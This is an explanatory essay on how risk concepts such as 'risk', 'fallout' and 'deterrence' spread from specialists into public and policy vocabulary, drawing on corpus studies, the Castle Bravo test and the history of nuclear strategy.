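# How New Risk Concepts Entered Public and Policy Vocabulary in Past Technological Transitions

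## What does it mean for a risk concept to enter the shared vocabulary?

New technologies bring dangers that at first have no common name. Physicists, engineers, doctors or officials usually notice such a danger first, and they coin a term for it or borrow one from another field. A few of those terms later appear in newspapers, opinion polls, statutes and treaties, and people with no technical training use them without explanation. Examples include "fallout" (radioactive dust that comes down after a nuclear explosion), "deterrence" (preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate), "greenhouse effect" (warming caused by heat-trapping gases) and "pandemic preparedness" (planning for a worldwide outbreak before it starts). Researchers and governments are now trying to establish terms for the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the history of the older terms is the main evidence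 of how long this takes and what it changes.

### Danger, concept and word

A danger exists whether or not anyone has noticed it. A risk concept is the idea of a particular danger, and a word is the label people attach to that idea. Writers often confuse the three, for instance when they date the discovery of a danger to the first appearance of its name.

A danger can exist well before people have a concept of it. The virus behind AIDS had been spreading for years before American doctors made their first diagnosis in 1981. A concept can also exist without the danger. The claim that electromagnetic fields around power lines cause leukaemia, which Mazur discusses in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, was easy to understand and repeat, but research does not support it. And a word can keep its spelling while its meaning changes. *A brief history of risk* (Li, Hills and Hertwig, 2020) gives the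 example of "broadcast", which 150 years ago meant scattering seed.

Drift is this kind of change in what a term refers to. *The Proliferation of 'at risk' in The Times* (Zinn, 2018) shows it in the London newspaper's use of "at risk". Early on, the newspaper used the phrase mostly for things in insurance and trade, but in the later twentieth century it used it for jobs, patients and children.

### The stages of uptake

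Uptake is the spread of a term from specialists into public recognition and official use. It starts when somebody coins the term or gives an old word a new technical sense. Specialist use follows, when only researchers, officials or engineers in one field use the term. A term has public recognition to the extent that people say they have heard of it, and it is in official use when it appears in law, treaties, doctrine, government plans or budgets.

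A term need not pass through these stages in order. "Pandemic preparedness" appeared in government plans before most people had reason to use it. A trigger event, meaning a visible occurrence after which use of a term rises sharply, can put a technical term in the headlines while specialists still disagree about its definition. Terms also lose influence. *The Science of Bureaucracy*, a history of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), follows the agency's framework for making decisions about risk from its rise to its partial breakdown, as disputes over how to determine risk grew in the 1990s.

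The lag between two stages is the time between their dates, so it can be no better than the dates themselves.

### How to date a stage, and what each method misses

Historians date a coinage by searching archives and dictionaries for its first use, but they can find only the earliest use that survives in searchable print. The term may have appeared earlier in a lecture or a classified memorandum, and newly digitized archives may push the date back, so a lag measured from the first known use is a minimum. Historians can also date a term too early by counting a use with a different meaning, such as "deterrence" in a treatise on punishment.

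Official use of a risk concept can be hard to date, even though official texts carry exact dates, because the word and the concept can enter a text separately. In 1973 the US Food and Drug Administration put the word "risk" into proposed rules on cancer-causing animal feeds. According to Nash (2016), in *From Safety to Risk*, the rules were meant only to push companies towards better tests, and the risk-based approach to regulation came later. Searching for the word would therefore date the change too early.

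Evidence of public recognition comes from polls, and pollsters rarely ask about a term until it is in the news. The first poll therefore shows that recognition had reached some level by that date, but gives little indication of when it began to rise. People can also recognise a term without understanding it. Someone can recognise "greenhouse effect" but confuse it with the hole in the ozone layer, and some respondents claim to know terms that they don't. Li and colleagues write that surveys of fear have a related problem, because the data go back only so far and the culture of the time influences the answers.

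For the years before the first poll, researchers usually rely on word counts. The best-known source is Google Books, whose 2012 release covers 8 million books and gives the number of times each string of one to five words occurs in each year. Dividing a word's count by the total number of words for that year gives its relative frequency. A rise in relative frequency doesn't necessarily mean that public interest grew.

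*Characterizing the Google Books corpus* (Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds, 2015) explains why a word's frequency in Google Books is an unsafe measure of its public use. The collection is like a library with one copy of each book, so a bestseller counts no more than a monograph that hardly anyone read. In the fiction collection, "Frodo" appears in the mid-1950s and then declines, with a few later spikes, which is a poor guide to how many people were reading Tolkien. A single prolific author can also raise a phrase's frequency. Scientific texts took up a growing share of the collection through the twentieth century. One sign of this is that the capitalised word "Figure", common in academic captions, overtook "figure" in the 1960s. This bias is the most damaging for risk terms, because an increase in specialist publishing can look like an increase in public use. Books may also trail events by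 roughly a decade.

Researchers still disagree about these biases. One team reported a surge since the 1980s in phrases typical of distorted thinking. In *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions*, Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald (2021) attributed it to a changing mix of books. The first team replied that growth in fiction was unlikely to explain the surge.

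A count also merges every sense of a word. "Fallout" from a bomb test and "fallout" from a minister's resignation add to the same total, so the curve can rise while talk of radiation falls. The public Google files give at most five words of context and omit author and title, which makes the senses hard to separate. Newspaper archives make this easier because they supply the whole article and its publication date, but each reflects one set of editors. In The Times between 1785 and 2009, use of "at risk" was irregular through the nineteenth century and rose sharply from the 1960s and 1970s onwards, according to CASS's project summary, *Understanding the discourse-semantic shift towards risk*.

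### What a word count can show: the case of "risk"

The study by Li and colleagues is a careful example of this method. They wanted to know whether "risk" had taken up a growing share of public discussion and whether its meaning had changed. They collected all five-word strings in Google Books that began or ended with the word and tracked the topics around it from 1850 to 2008. They checked their results against a 400-million-word collection of American English that keeps the shares of fiction and other genres steady from decade to decade, and against the 1.8 million articles that the New York Times published between 1987 and 2007.

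"Risk" became about four times as frequent after the 1950s, climbing steeply from about 1970. French, German, Italian and Spanish books show similar rises. So does the genre-balanced American collection, where academic publishing cannot easily explain the rise. "Danger" and "fear" declined over two centuries and "hazard" stayed rare, so writers were not simply paying more attention to threats in general.

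Li and colleagues took the pleasantness ratings that modern readers had given to 13,915 English words and averaged the ratings of the words that appeared near "risk" in each year. The average fell more or less steadily from 1800 to 2000. In the early 1800s, the words near "risk" were rated more pleasant than those near "danger", "fear", "hazard" or "death". By the end of the twentieth century, they were rated less pleasant than those near "death".

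Change of meaning took more machinery. For each pair of words *x* and *y*, the method compares how often they occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PPMI(*x*, *y*) = max(0, log [ p(*x*, *y*) / (p(*x*) · p(*y*)) ])

The score is zero when two words appear together no more often than chance predicts, and it rises as they appear together more often than that. A word's full set of scores, compressed to 300 numbers, describes the contexts in which people use it. Comparing a word's numbers for 1820 with its numbers for 2000 gives a similarity between 0 and 1, where 1 means no change.

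| Word | Google Books, 1820 against 2000 | Genre-balanced American English, 1820 against 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| risk | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| danger | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| fear | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| hazard | 0.56 | 0.54 |

"Risk" shifted furthest in meaning in both collections, although "hazard" was not far behind in the American one. In the American collection, the words closest to "risk" in 1820 were "loss", "expense", "danger", "trouble" and "run". In 2000 they were "disease", "diabetes", "cancer", "rate" and "factors".

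Li and colleagues find it puzzling that the words appearing near "risk" became more negative while its meaning moved towards measurement and prevention. The word's use in medicine may explain both changes. Epidemiologists write about "risk factors" in order to prevent disease, but the method scores "risk" by the pleasantness of the words around it, and "cancer" gets a low rating whatever the purpose of the sentence.

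The topics around the word also followed events. War dominated in the later nineteenth century, and a nuclear topic peaked around 1985. AIDS appeared within two years of the first American diagnosis and peaked around 1995, as did American deaths from the disease. That lag is short for books and shows that the delay is not always ten years.

The study cannot trace a single concept, because Li and colleagues deliberately counted different senses of "risk" together. Actuaries use the word for the size of a loss weighted by its probability, economists for the variance of returns, and most other people for something closer to dread.

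### How "risk" became an official word

Boyd (2012), in *Genealogies of Risk*, finds that for about three decades after 1945 American regulators wrote mainly about "safety", "hazard" and "endangerment" rather than "risk". Boyd also finds that officials thought numerical risk assessment too uncertain to base decisions on. By the 1950s, food regulators were using a hundredfold margin of safety, which allowed people about a hundredth of the dose that had not harmed animals. The word "risk" does not appear in the 1970 clean-air statute, and Nash found that nobody proposed risk as a framework in the hearings beforehand.

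The vocabulary came largely from nuclear engineering and defence planning. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission published a study of the "possibilities and consequences" of major reactor accidents. The engineer Frank Farmer proposed a risk criterion for siting reactors in 1967, and Chauncey Starr, a physicist and advocate of nuclear energy, published "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk" in Science in 1969. The successor to the 1957 study, published in 1975, was "an assessment of accident risks". A 1972 pesticide law prohibited "unreasonable risk to man or the environment", but pesticides were a special case because legislators had long treated them as both poisonous and necessary and had weighed their costs against their benefits.

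The change then came quickly. Boyd places all of it between the mid-1970s and the early 1980s. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out a workplace limit on benzene because the regulator had not demonstrated a "significant risk". The decision cited the arguments of Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist and a founding member of the Society for Risk Analysis. Wilson is a clear example of a carrier, a person who brings a term from one setting into another. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published its manual on risk assessment in federal agencies. The same year, the head of the EPA, William Ruckelshaus, argued for the approach in the journal Science.

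The lag depends heavily on what counts as official use. The pesticide law came five years after Farmer's paper, and the 1983 manual came sixteen years after it. The longer figure is better, because by 1983 agencies had a shared procedure to go with the word.

Boyd and Nash emphasise different causes. Boyd stresses better chemical analysis, which in the 1960s and early 1970s revealed far more potential harms than a simple idea of safety could handle. Nash emphasises Cold War planners and the policy schools that took up their methods. On either account, thinking in terms of risk meant that regulators had to estimate a number and decide how much risk was acceptable, rather than give a yes or no answer about whether something was safe. According to Boyd's *De-Risking Environmental Law*, risk assessment later became the foundation of the EPA's major programmes on toxic chemicals, pollution and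 hazardous waste.

### What makes a concept usable

A well-known term may still be of little practical use. A usable concept lets different people identify the same danger, recognise its signs, judge its size and link it to an action.

Two approaches to regulating cancer-causing chemicals show how a concept can have some of these parts and lack others. The Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958, barred any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals. It had a danger everyone could agree on, a sign (tumours in a properly run test) and an action (a ban). But it ignored the size of the risk, so a trace of a weak carcinogen fell under the same ban as a large dose of a strong one. The risk-assessment procedure of the 1980s included size but no action. *Introduction to Symposium*, a law-journal essay, lists the four phases into which the National Academy of Sciences divides it: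 hazard identification, dose-response assessment, exposure assessment and risk characterisation. These phases identify the danger and estimate its size, but the framework left the choice of action to a separate step, "risk management", where the disputes continued. In 1996 Congress replaced the Delaney ban, as it applied to pesticide residues, with a single risk-based standard.

### Why these terms, and the problem of survivors

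"Fallout", "deterrence", "greenhouse effect" and "pandemic preparedness" are useful to compare because they came from such different sources: weapons tests, criminal law, atmospheric physics and public health planning. "Nuclear winter" (the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause), "ozone depletion" (the thinning of the layer that screens out ultraviolet light) and "grey goo" (runaway self-copying machines) belong with them because people named those harms before anyone had seen them, as is also true of several AI terms.

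But all seven are survivors, and most new words vanish. The usual records don't show this because a word has to be fairly popular before a dictionary will admit it, as Quartz's *The complex process that dictionaries use to decide which words are obsolete* points out. Live Science's *Physicists Explore The Rise And Fall Of Words* quotes the physicist Matjaž Perc, who analysed Google's scanned books, as saying that many new words appear but are popular only briefly and soon die out.

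Collections of past warnings have the same weakness. Mazur studied 31 cases from 1948 to 1971, old enough for scientists to have settled many of them. But Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* notes that an earlier researcher had picked them as controversial public issues, which excluded warnings that never became controversies. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, acknowledge that most cases in the European Environment Agency's reports on early warnings are ones that governments ignored and that proved right. They looked for false alarms instead, and PreventionWeb, the United Nations' disaster-risk website, reports that only four of 88 supposed false alarms were clear cases. Their search corrects one bias but still misses warnings so obscure that nobody ever called them false.

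An average lag calculated only from famous terms is too short because it leaves out the slowest cases, the terms that never reached official use and so have no lag to measure. Survival analysis addresses this by keeping unfinished cases in the calculation as "censored" observations. *Making "fetch" happen* (2018) applies the method to nonstandard words online, treating words still growing as censored, to find what predicts the start of decline. Words that appeared in a wider range of linguistic contexts lasted longer. Each one-unit rise in that measure multiplied the rate at which words began to decline by about 0.72. Slang is very different from treaty language, and no comparable list exists of risk terms that specialists coined but that never caught on.

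## How did "fallout" become a household word?

The dust called fallout begins as fragments of split uranium or plutonium atoms, many of them intensely radioactive. The heat of the explosion vaporises these fragments along with the bomb casing. After an explosion high in the air, the vapour condenses on little more than specks of casing and dust, forming particles so fine that they take days or even months to come down. An explosion at ground level is far dirtier because the fireball draws up enormous quantities of soil, rock or coral. The radioactive vapour coats these grains, and the heavier ones fall within hours.

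Those hours matter because the radiation weakens quickly at first. Forecasters in the early 1950s used a simple rule for it:

I(*t*) = I(1) × *t*^(−1.2)

Here I(1) is the intensity one hour after the explosion and *t* is the time in hours. Fallout is about ten times weaker after seven hours than after one, and about a hundred times weaker after two days. Grains that land the same morning are therefore much more dangerous than they would be a month later.

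### From "sediment" to "fallout"

The first nuclear test, code-named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Before the test, scientists estimated how fast particles of different sizes would fall. Afterwards, monitors detected the debris on the ground several hundred miles away. According to *Fallout Forecasting* (Kennedy, 1986), a history from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, they called it "sediment".

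Kennedy found no use of "fallout" as a noun in anything written before the 1946 tests at Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands. The noun appears in the papers of Operation Sandstone, a 1948 test series at nearby Eniwetok Atoll. Wellerstein's *Castle Bravo at 60* (2014) relies on Kennedy to date the noun to around 1948. Kennedy worked only from written reports, but the scientists seem not to have used the noun until about three years after they first measured fallout.

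The public also heard about the danger early, under other names. Newsweek reported in November 1945 that radioactive strawboard had spoiled film at an Eastman Kodak plant. In 1948 David Bradley, a doctor who had monitored radiation at the Bikini tests, described the contaminated ships there in the book *No Place to Hide*. Jacobs (2012), in *Radiation as Cultural Talisman*, found that the press before 1954 generally wrote of "residual" or "lingering" radiation. Those words suggest that radiation stays where the bomb went off, although it can travel a hundred miles.

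Official advice encouraged the same impression. A survival booklet from the Executive Office of the President told citizens that radioactivity from atomic bursts was "much less to be feared than blast and heat", except after underwater or ground explosions, which turned out to be the important cases. The noun was just reaching popular science magazines. Science News' *Predict A-Bomb Fall-out* (1954) appeared on 27 February, two days before the explosion that made the word famous.

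### Castle Bravo, 1 March 1954

By then the forecasters had a word for fallout but a poor idea of how far it could reach. Their best evidence was Mike, a 10.4-megaton explosion at Eniwetok in 1952 (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). Monitors could account for only about 5 per cent of its debris. Some officers concluded that the rest had stayed in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where it would lose most of its radioactivity before coming down. Wellerstein's simpler explanation is that the wind had blown most of the debris north, while the monitors had mapped only what went south.

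Bravo was the first shot of the Castle series at Bikini and tested a hydrogen bomb design compact enough for an aircraft to carry. The task force fired it at 6:45 a.m. on an artificial extension of one of the atoll's islands, above a coral reef. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the yield was 15 because both kinds of lithium in the fuel reacted, and they had assumed only one would.

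Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, used the task force's records to reconstruct what followed. Within seconds the fireball was more than three miles across, and it carried up about ten million tons of pulverised coral. The forecasters had assumed the fallout would come from a column 15 miles wide, but ten minutes after the explosion the head of the cloud was 75 miles across and still growing. Within five hours, potentially lethal fallout was reaching the uninhabited northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away.

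White powder fell on houses, food and water in the inhabited part of Rongelap, and children played in it. Ships evacuated the residents two days later. In all, the Americans removed 236 Marshall Islanders and 28 of their own servicemen from the contaminated atolls. They left about 400 people on Ailuk Atoll, although the expected doses there exceeded the limit for task force personnel and, according to Kunkle and Ristvet, two ships were available. Popular Mechanics' *How a U.S. Bomb Test Became a Nuclear Disaster* (2026) reports that the National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout from American tests might account for 55 per cent of cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and neighbouring Ailinginae.

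Why the fallout reached them is still disputed. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency responsible for nuclear weapons development, told reporters on 31 March that the wind had not followed the forecast. Wellerstein also blames a change of wind. But Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the winds that mattered were only about 10 degrees off the forecast, within the normal error. They do not blame the unexpected yield either, because a 7-megaton shot later in the series produced a cloud of similar height and breadth. In their account, the cause was an enormous cloud full of heavy grains, which the forecasters had not thought possible.

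Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, so neither was a disinterested judge of the people who ran the test. But their explanation hardly flatters the planners, and the task force's own weather officers had objected to Strauss's version within two weeks. The cause matters for the concept of fallout because, if the cloud rather than the wind was to blame, Bravo was not a freak accident, and any large explosion at ground level would do the same thing, including one in a war.

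### Why the boat ended the secrecy

On the morning of the test, a Japanese tuna boat, the Daigo Fukuryu Maru (Lucky Dragon No. 5), was fishing about 85 miles east of the explosion, outside the declared danger area. Ash fell on its 23 crew members, and all were ill when they reached the port of Yaizu on 14 March.

Jacobs notes that the New York Times had reported the islanders' exposure on 12 March, before the boat's story broke. But the islanders lived in a territory under American administration, and the AEC controlled what anyone could learn about them. It had no such control in Japan. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) includes cables in which the embassy in Tokyo complained that sensitive data on the fallout had reached the Japanese press. The Japanese government replied that it had no atomic secrecy rules. American specialists refused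 on security grounds to tell the crew's doctors what the ash contained. The boat had also brought home contaminated tuna, so the story was about food as well as weapons.

Strauss suggested to the president's press secretary that the boat was probably a "Red spy ship". Japan's foreign ministry investigated the crew and found no communist connections. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. Jacobs attributes the death to radiation, while Kunkle and Ristvet report that some American doctors blamed infection from repeated blood transfusions. In January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million for losses from Bravo and the other tests.

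### From quotation marks to plain use

Jacobs found that the New York Times still put "fall-out" in quotation marks throughout the spring of 1954. Time's *How Fatal Is the Fall-Out* did the same late that year. By the mid-1950s "fallout" had almost entirely replaced "residual" and "lingering" radiation. The word therefore took six or seven years to pass from specialist use to everyday newspaper use, nearly all of them before Bravo.

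Google's scanned books show the same jump, and the newspaper evidence makes it unlikely that specialist publishing alone caused it. But neither source measures how many people knew the word.

Films helped too. In the Japanese film *Godzilla* (1954), a hydrogen bomb test wakes a monster, and an early scene shows a fishing boat bursting into flames, which the director said was a deliberate reference to the Lucky Dragon. *The Incredible Shrinking Man* (1957) opens with a man on a pleasure boat drifting through a glittering cloud from a nuclear test.

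Ralph Lapp, a physicist who wrote for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, did the most to spread the technical idea. In *Civil Defenses Outmoded by New H-Bombs*, he wrote that the Hiroshima bomb had struck about 7 square miles and the 1952 hydrogen bomb about 300. Fallout would endanger a still larger area. Lapp estimated that a 15-megaton bomb exploded near the ground would give everyone within an area of 4,000 square miles a serious or lethal dose on the first day, and that fifty such bombs could blanket the entire north-eastern United States. The arithmetic is plausible, since fifty areas of that size come to 200,000 square miles, a little more than New England, New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania together. His 1955 articles went on to discuss government secrecy, the persistence of fallout and its spread around the world.

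Newsweek reported in November 1954 that the AEC and the civil defence authorities were in a bitter private dispute over whether to tell the public the truth. The AEC published its figures in February 1955, nearly a year after the test. Strauss (1955) opened *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions* with a definition: "'Fallout' is the word now applied to a phenomenon" that follows a nuclear explosion. According to the attached report, about 7,000 square miles had been so contaminated that survival might have depended on evacuation or shelter. That area was larger than Lapp's, although the two figures were based on different thresholds.

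The report also gave readers a way to judge the danger by distance:

| Distance downwind | Estimated effect on people who stayed outdoors for 36 hours |
|---|---|
| up to about 140 miles | serious threat to the lives of nearly everyone |
| about 160 miles | serious threat to about half |
| about 190 miles | serious threat to 5 to 10 per cent |
| 220 miles or more | deaths unlikely |

Maps made these distances easier to grasp. Planners and journalists laid the outline of Bravo's fallout over the United States, and the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024) includes a 1954 version covering the north-east. Wellerstein describes such overlays as a common way to show what nuclear war would do to the country. The best-known outline, a narrow cigar, was probably wrong. Three research groups had drawn different patterns, and measurements of a later test best fit the widest. The maps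 still correctly showed that the danger extended far beyond the target.

### Between complacency and panic

With the 1955 report, fallout from a wartime attack became a concept people could use. It had a name, recognisable signs in falling ash and a clicking Geiger counter, and a size that could be read off a map. There was also practical advice on shelter. The first floor of a wooden house would halve the radiation, an ordinary basement would cut it to a tenth, and a cellar under three feet of earth would cut it to about one five-thousandth. *Residual Radiation in Relation to Civil Defense*, a draft from the Federal Civil Defense Administration, revised a 1951 bulletin because new weapons had made serious fallout more likely.

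Officials set the tone of this advice deliberately. *Between complacency and panic* (Henderson, 2020) describes how the Eisenhower administration drew on psychological research to manage public emotion. Officials feared that hysteria would leave people unable to act in an attack and that complacency would leave them unprepared. In April 1954, weeks after Bravo, Eisenhower warned business leaders against both exaggerating the danger and growing complacent.

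Steering between the two was harder when the government's own tests caused the danger. The 1955 report said that all the tests so far had given the average American about as much radiation as one chest X-ray. Strauss also presented the tests as protection, since without them the country would not have known how far fallout could spread. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Atomic Test Effects in the Nevada Test Site Region* (1955) told people living near the site that they were "active participants" in the test programme.

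In May 1957 the journalist Paul Jacobs reported in The Reporter on leukaemia, hair loss and dead sheep in areas where clouds from the Nevada tests had passed. Such cases cannot show that fallout caused a particular illness, but they did show that the national average was a poor guide to conditions in St. George, Utah, and so a weak reassurance for its residents, who had breathed contaminated air for sixteen days.

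### Strontium-90, "sunshine units" and baby teeth

In the later 1950s, public debate moved from the ash that a future war would produce to the thin worldwide fallout from tests already under way. People used the word "fallout" for both, although the dangers were very different.

| | Fallout near a ground explosion | Worldwide fallout from tests |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | radiation sickness, often death within weeks | possible cancers and inherited damage over decades |
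| Signs | ash, Geiger counter readings | traces in milk, bones and teeth that only a laboratory can find |
| Size | lethal over thousands of square miles | a small dose to almost everyone, with experts divided over the effect |
| Action | shelter, washing, evacuation | stopping the tests |

Strontium-90 worried people most. It has a half-life of 28 years and behaves chemically like calcium. Rain carries it to the soil, grass takes it up, cows eat the grass, and children who drink the milk build it into their bones. Congressional hearings in 1955 dealt with the effects of testing in Nevada. Hearings in 1957 gathered the scientific evidence on fallout in general, including its effects on people, and gave critics of the tests a public record to quote.

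The official terms for strontium sounded cheerful. Since 1953 the government had been tracing it around the world in a study called Project Sunshine, and scientists measured it in "sunshine units". One unit was a millionth of a millionth of a curie of strontium-90 per gram of calcium in the body. The limit was 100 units for the general public and 1,000 for nuclear workers. Kunkle and Ristvet trace the project's name to the good weather that East Coast visitors could expect in Santa Monica, California, where its sponsor, the RAND Corporation, was based. If so, nobody chose the name to calm the public. But "sunshine unit" sounded like a euphemism once it appeared in public debate, and scientists replaced it with "strontium unit". By then newspapers, Congress and the AEC itself were all using "fallout", so a softer name for one ingredient was unlikely to draw attention away from it.

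In August 1958 Herman Kalckar, a biochemist at Johns Hopkins University, argued in Nature for measuring how much strontium-90 children were absorbing, and for reporting the results in a way that encouraged neither complacency nor fear. That winter a group of scientists and citizens in St. Louis began collecting children's baby teeth. Teeth absorb strontium from a child's diet as they form, so teeth from children born in different years show how exposure changed. Louise Reiss, the doctor who ran the survey, published the first results in Science in 1961. They showed strontium-90 rising in children born during the early 1950s. Families eventually sent in hundreds of thousands of teeth. The survey gave parents evidence of fallout in their own children, though it did not show that any child had become ill.

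### How much did the word contribute to the 1963 test ban?

Demands to stop testing began almost at once. In April 1954 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement", and Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to end the tests in their area. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a pause the same month, arguing that the Soviet Union could use it to catch up. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the Americans soon followed. On 5 August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

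The National Security Archive credits Bravo with helping to start the movement that eventually led to the treaty, but there are good rival explanations. The Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments in October 1962, only ten months before the signing, whereas Bravo came nine years before. Kennedy's government also hoped a ban would slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. Ploughshares' *Sixty Years Under the Shadow of Castle Bravo* quotes Rose Gottemoeller, a senior American arms control official, who mentioned both the crisis and the mothers who found radioactive material in their children's milk.

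Either concern about fallout or the difficulty of verification could explain why the treaty left out underground tests. Such tests release little fallout, but small ones could also pass for earthquakes, whereas each side could detect explosions in the air from a distance, and the negotiators could not agree on inspections. A clause forbidding even underground explosions that spread "radioactive debris" beyond a country's borders is better evidence of concern about fallout, because verification explains it less easily. The preamble also states a wish to end the contamination of the environment by radioactive substances. The treaty expresses the concept of fallout without using the word.

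Public alarm therefore probably explains much of why governments were discussing a ban, and some of what the ban said. It does not explain why they signed in 1963, since alarm was already high in 1957 and had not prevented the return to testing in 1961. It also did not stop weapons development. The United States has carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, most of them underground after the treaty. Far fewer people campaigned against the tests once they no longer put strontium in milk.

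### "Fallout" without the radiation

According to HistoryNet, people were using "fallout" for the effects of a disagreement within a few years of the word gaining its nuclear sense. As in the nuclear sense, these effects are unwelcome, arrive after the event and often affect people who had nothing to do with it. But the figurative sense lost the parts of the idea that let people act on the danger, such as a dose to measure or a cellar to shelter in.

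This drift seems to have done little damage to the technical term. Context usually makes the meaning clear, and a writer can add "nuclear" or "radioactive" where it does not. "Deterrence" moved the other way, from criminal law into nuclear strategy. Confusion was more likely within the nuclear sense of "fallout", which covered both ash that could kill in weeks and traces whose effects scientists were still debating. Someone who heard in 1957 that there was "fallout" in the milk had reason to think of the Lucky Dragon, although the doses were far smaller.

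## How did "deterrence" move from criminal law to nuclear policy?

An English criminologist coined "deterrence" about a century before anyone applied it to nuclear weapons. The verb "deter" came into English in the sixteenth century from the Latin *deterreo*, "to frighten", and means to keep people from doing something by making them afraid of the consequences. Unlike "fallout", "deterrence" names a way of preventing a danger, in this case a nuclear attack. The historian of science Benjamin Wilson follows the word from prisons to nuclear strategy in *Strange Stability* (2025).

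### A theory of punishment

In the eighteenth century, the Milanese philosopher Cesare Beccaria argued that punishment should fit the crime, and that swift and certain punishment prevents more crime than harsh punishment. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described criminals as having "rational agency", so fear of punishment could influence them. In the 1850s, the criminologist T.B.L. Baker coined the noun "deterrence" for this effect. Under this theory, a court punishes to prevent future crimes rather than to repay a past one.

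Many criminologists disagreed with deterrence theory. Some thought crime was a disease, and in 1938 a sceptic objected that the theory expected a "complicated mental performance" from criminals. Supporters had begun to treat deterrence as a quantity, and one wrote in 1924 that the severity of a punishment had no relation to "the amount of deterrence". Nuclear strategists later argued over the same two questions, whether the other side calculates and how much deterrence is enough.

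### Bombers as policemen

After the First World War, supporters of the League of Nations compared states to citizens and war to crime. Some wanted an international police force of bomber aircraft. Lord Davies wrote in 1930 that such a force would work by "deterring the would-be aggressor from the crime of war". In 1945 Harold Stassen, an American delegate to the conference that wrote the United Nations charter, proposed giving the UN an air force with atomic weapons. He later called the idea "atoms for police".

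Bernard Brodie, a naval analyst at Yale, came to nuclear policy from military strategy. In essays published in 1946, he argued that an aggressor who faced atomic retaliation would suffer more destruction than any defeated country in history, even if it won. He concluded that the United States should make sure it could retaliate after an attack, and that its armed forces should exist mainly to prevent wars. He also argued that the attacker's beliefs matter more than the facts, so retaliation need not be certain as long as the attacker believes there is "a good chance of it" (extract reprinted in *Brodie and the Bomb*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013).

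The noun "deterrence" does not appear in these essays, as Wilson points out, but "deterrent" was already in use. Krepon (2014), in *Brodie at the Beginning*, quotes Brodie's remark that the bomb might be "a powerful deterrent to direct aggression". In 1946 William Borden, a Yale law student, published a book disputing the idea that bombs on both sides would act as a "mutual deterrent". A deterrent is a thing, such as a bomb or a prison, whereas deterrence is an effect that a government can aim for, budget for and try to measure.

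### Lawyers bring in the noun

The earliest use of "deterrence" in nuclear policy that Wilson reports came in September 1951, when Senator Brien McMahon complained in Congress about spending "sixty billions for deterrence this year". He wanted the country to rely more on atomic bombs, which he expected to become cheaper to make than tanks. McMahon had run the criminal division of the Department of Justice in the 1930s and had written about criminal deterrence. Gordon Dean, who had assisted him there and later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, used "deterrence" in a 1953 book. Dean thought hundreds of thousands of bombs would not provide much more deterrence than a few thousand.

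Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, a lawyer, announced the policy of "massive retaliation" in January 1954. He compared it to a community security system that deters burglars by catching and punishing thieves. His speech left the impression that the United States would answer a communist invasion with hydrogen bombs on Moscow and Beijing, but he soon denied that it would turn every local war into a world war.

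The political scientist William Kaufmann examined that threat in November 1954. He argued that a threat deters only if it has "credibility", meaning that the other side believes the threatener is able and willing to carry it out. The Soviet Union would soon have enough hydrogen bombs to destroy American cities, so it might doubt that an American president would sacrifice New York because Soviet troops had taken West Berlin. Kaufmann recommended that the United States "fit the punishment to the crime" by building up non-nuclear forces so that it could respond to each attack in kind.

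The word "deterrence" entered the nuclear debate six years after the bombing of Hiroshima, and by 1955 it was the central term of American security studies. In 1957 a panel of government advisers called its report to President Eisenhower "Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age". These dates cover only officials and strategists, so they do not show how many members of the public knew the word.

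Wilson gives two reasons for the delay. "Deterrence" was a technical term in criminology, so it did not reach nuclear policy until people with legal training began working on it. Many American officials also doubted that threats would work on the Soviet leadership. Borden thought fear of punishment would hardly stop Stalin if it failed to stop pickpockets. In 1950 the State Department official Paul Nitze wrote in NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy, that atomic superiority was probably enough to prevent a Soviet attack for the moment, but might not be once the Soviet Union had more bombs.

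Lawyers brought the noun "deterrence" into nuclear policy, but their role explains little of the delay, since writers on international affairs had been using "deter" and "deterrent" for decades. Changing views of the Soviet leadership better explain the noun's later spread. Stalin died in 1953, relations eased a little, and the noun became common over the next two years.

### Was the concept already complete in 1946?

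Many writers on strategy trace nuclear deterrence to Bernard Brodie. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits him with the first cogent statement of the idea. Austin Long's *Deterrence: From Cold War to Long War* (2008), a history for the research organisation RAND, also starts the nuclear story with Brodie. It finds the general idea of deterrence in Thucydides, who wrote in the fifth century BC that states "think twice" when they fear each other.

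If they are right, only the label was missing in 1946, and a historian who searched for "deterrence" would date the idea five years too late. Wilson gives the word a larger role, arguing that American officials took a way of thinking from criminal law along with the noun, with the Soviet Union as the offender and the United States as "policeman, jailer, and judge". Dulles's reference to burglars and Kaufmann's advice about fitting the punishment to the crime are good evidence that the comparison with criminal law influenced how people argued.

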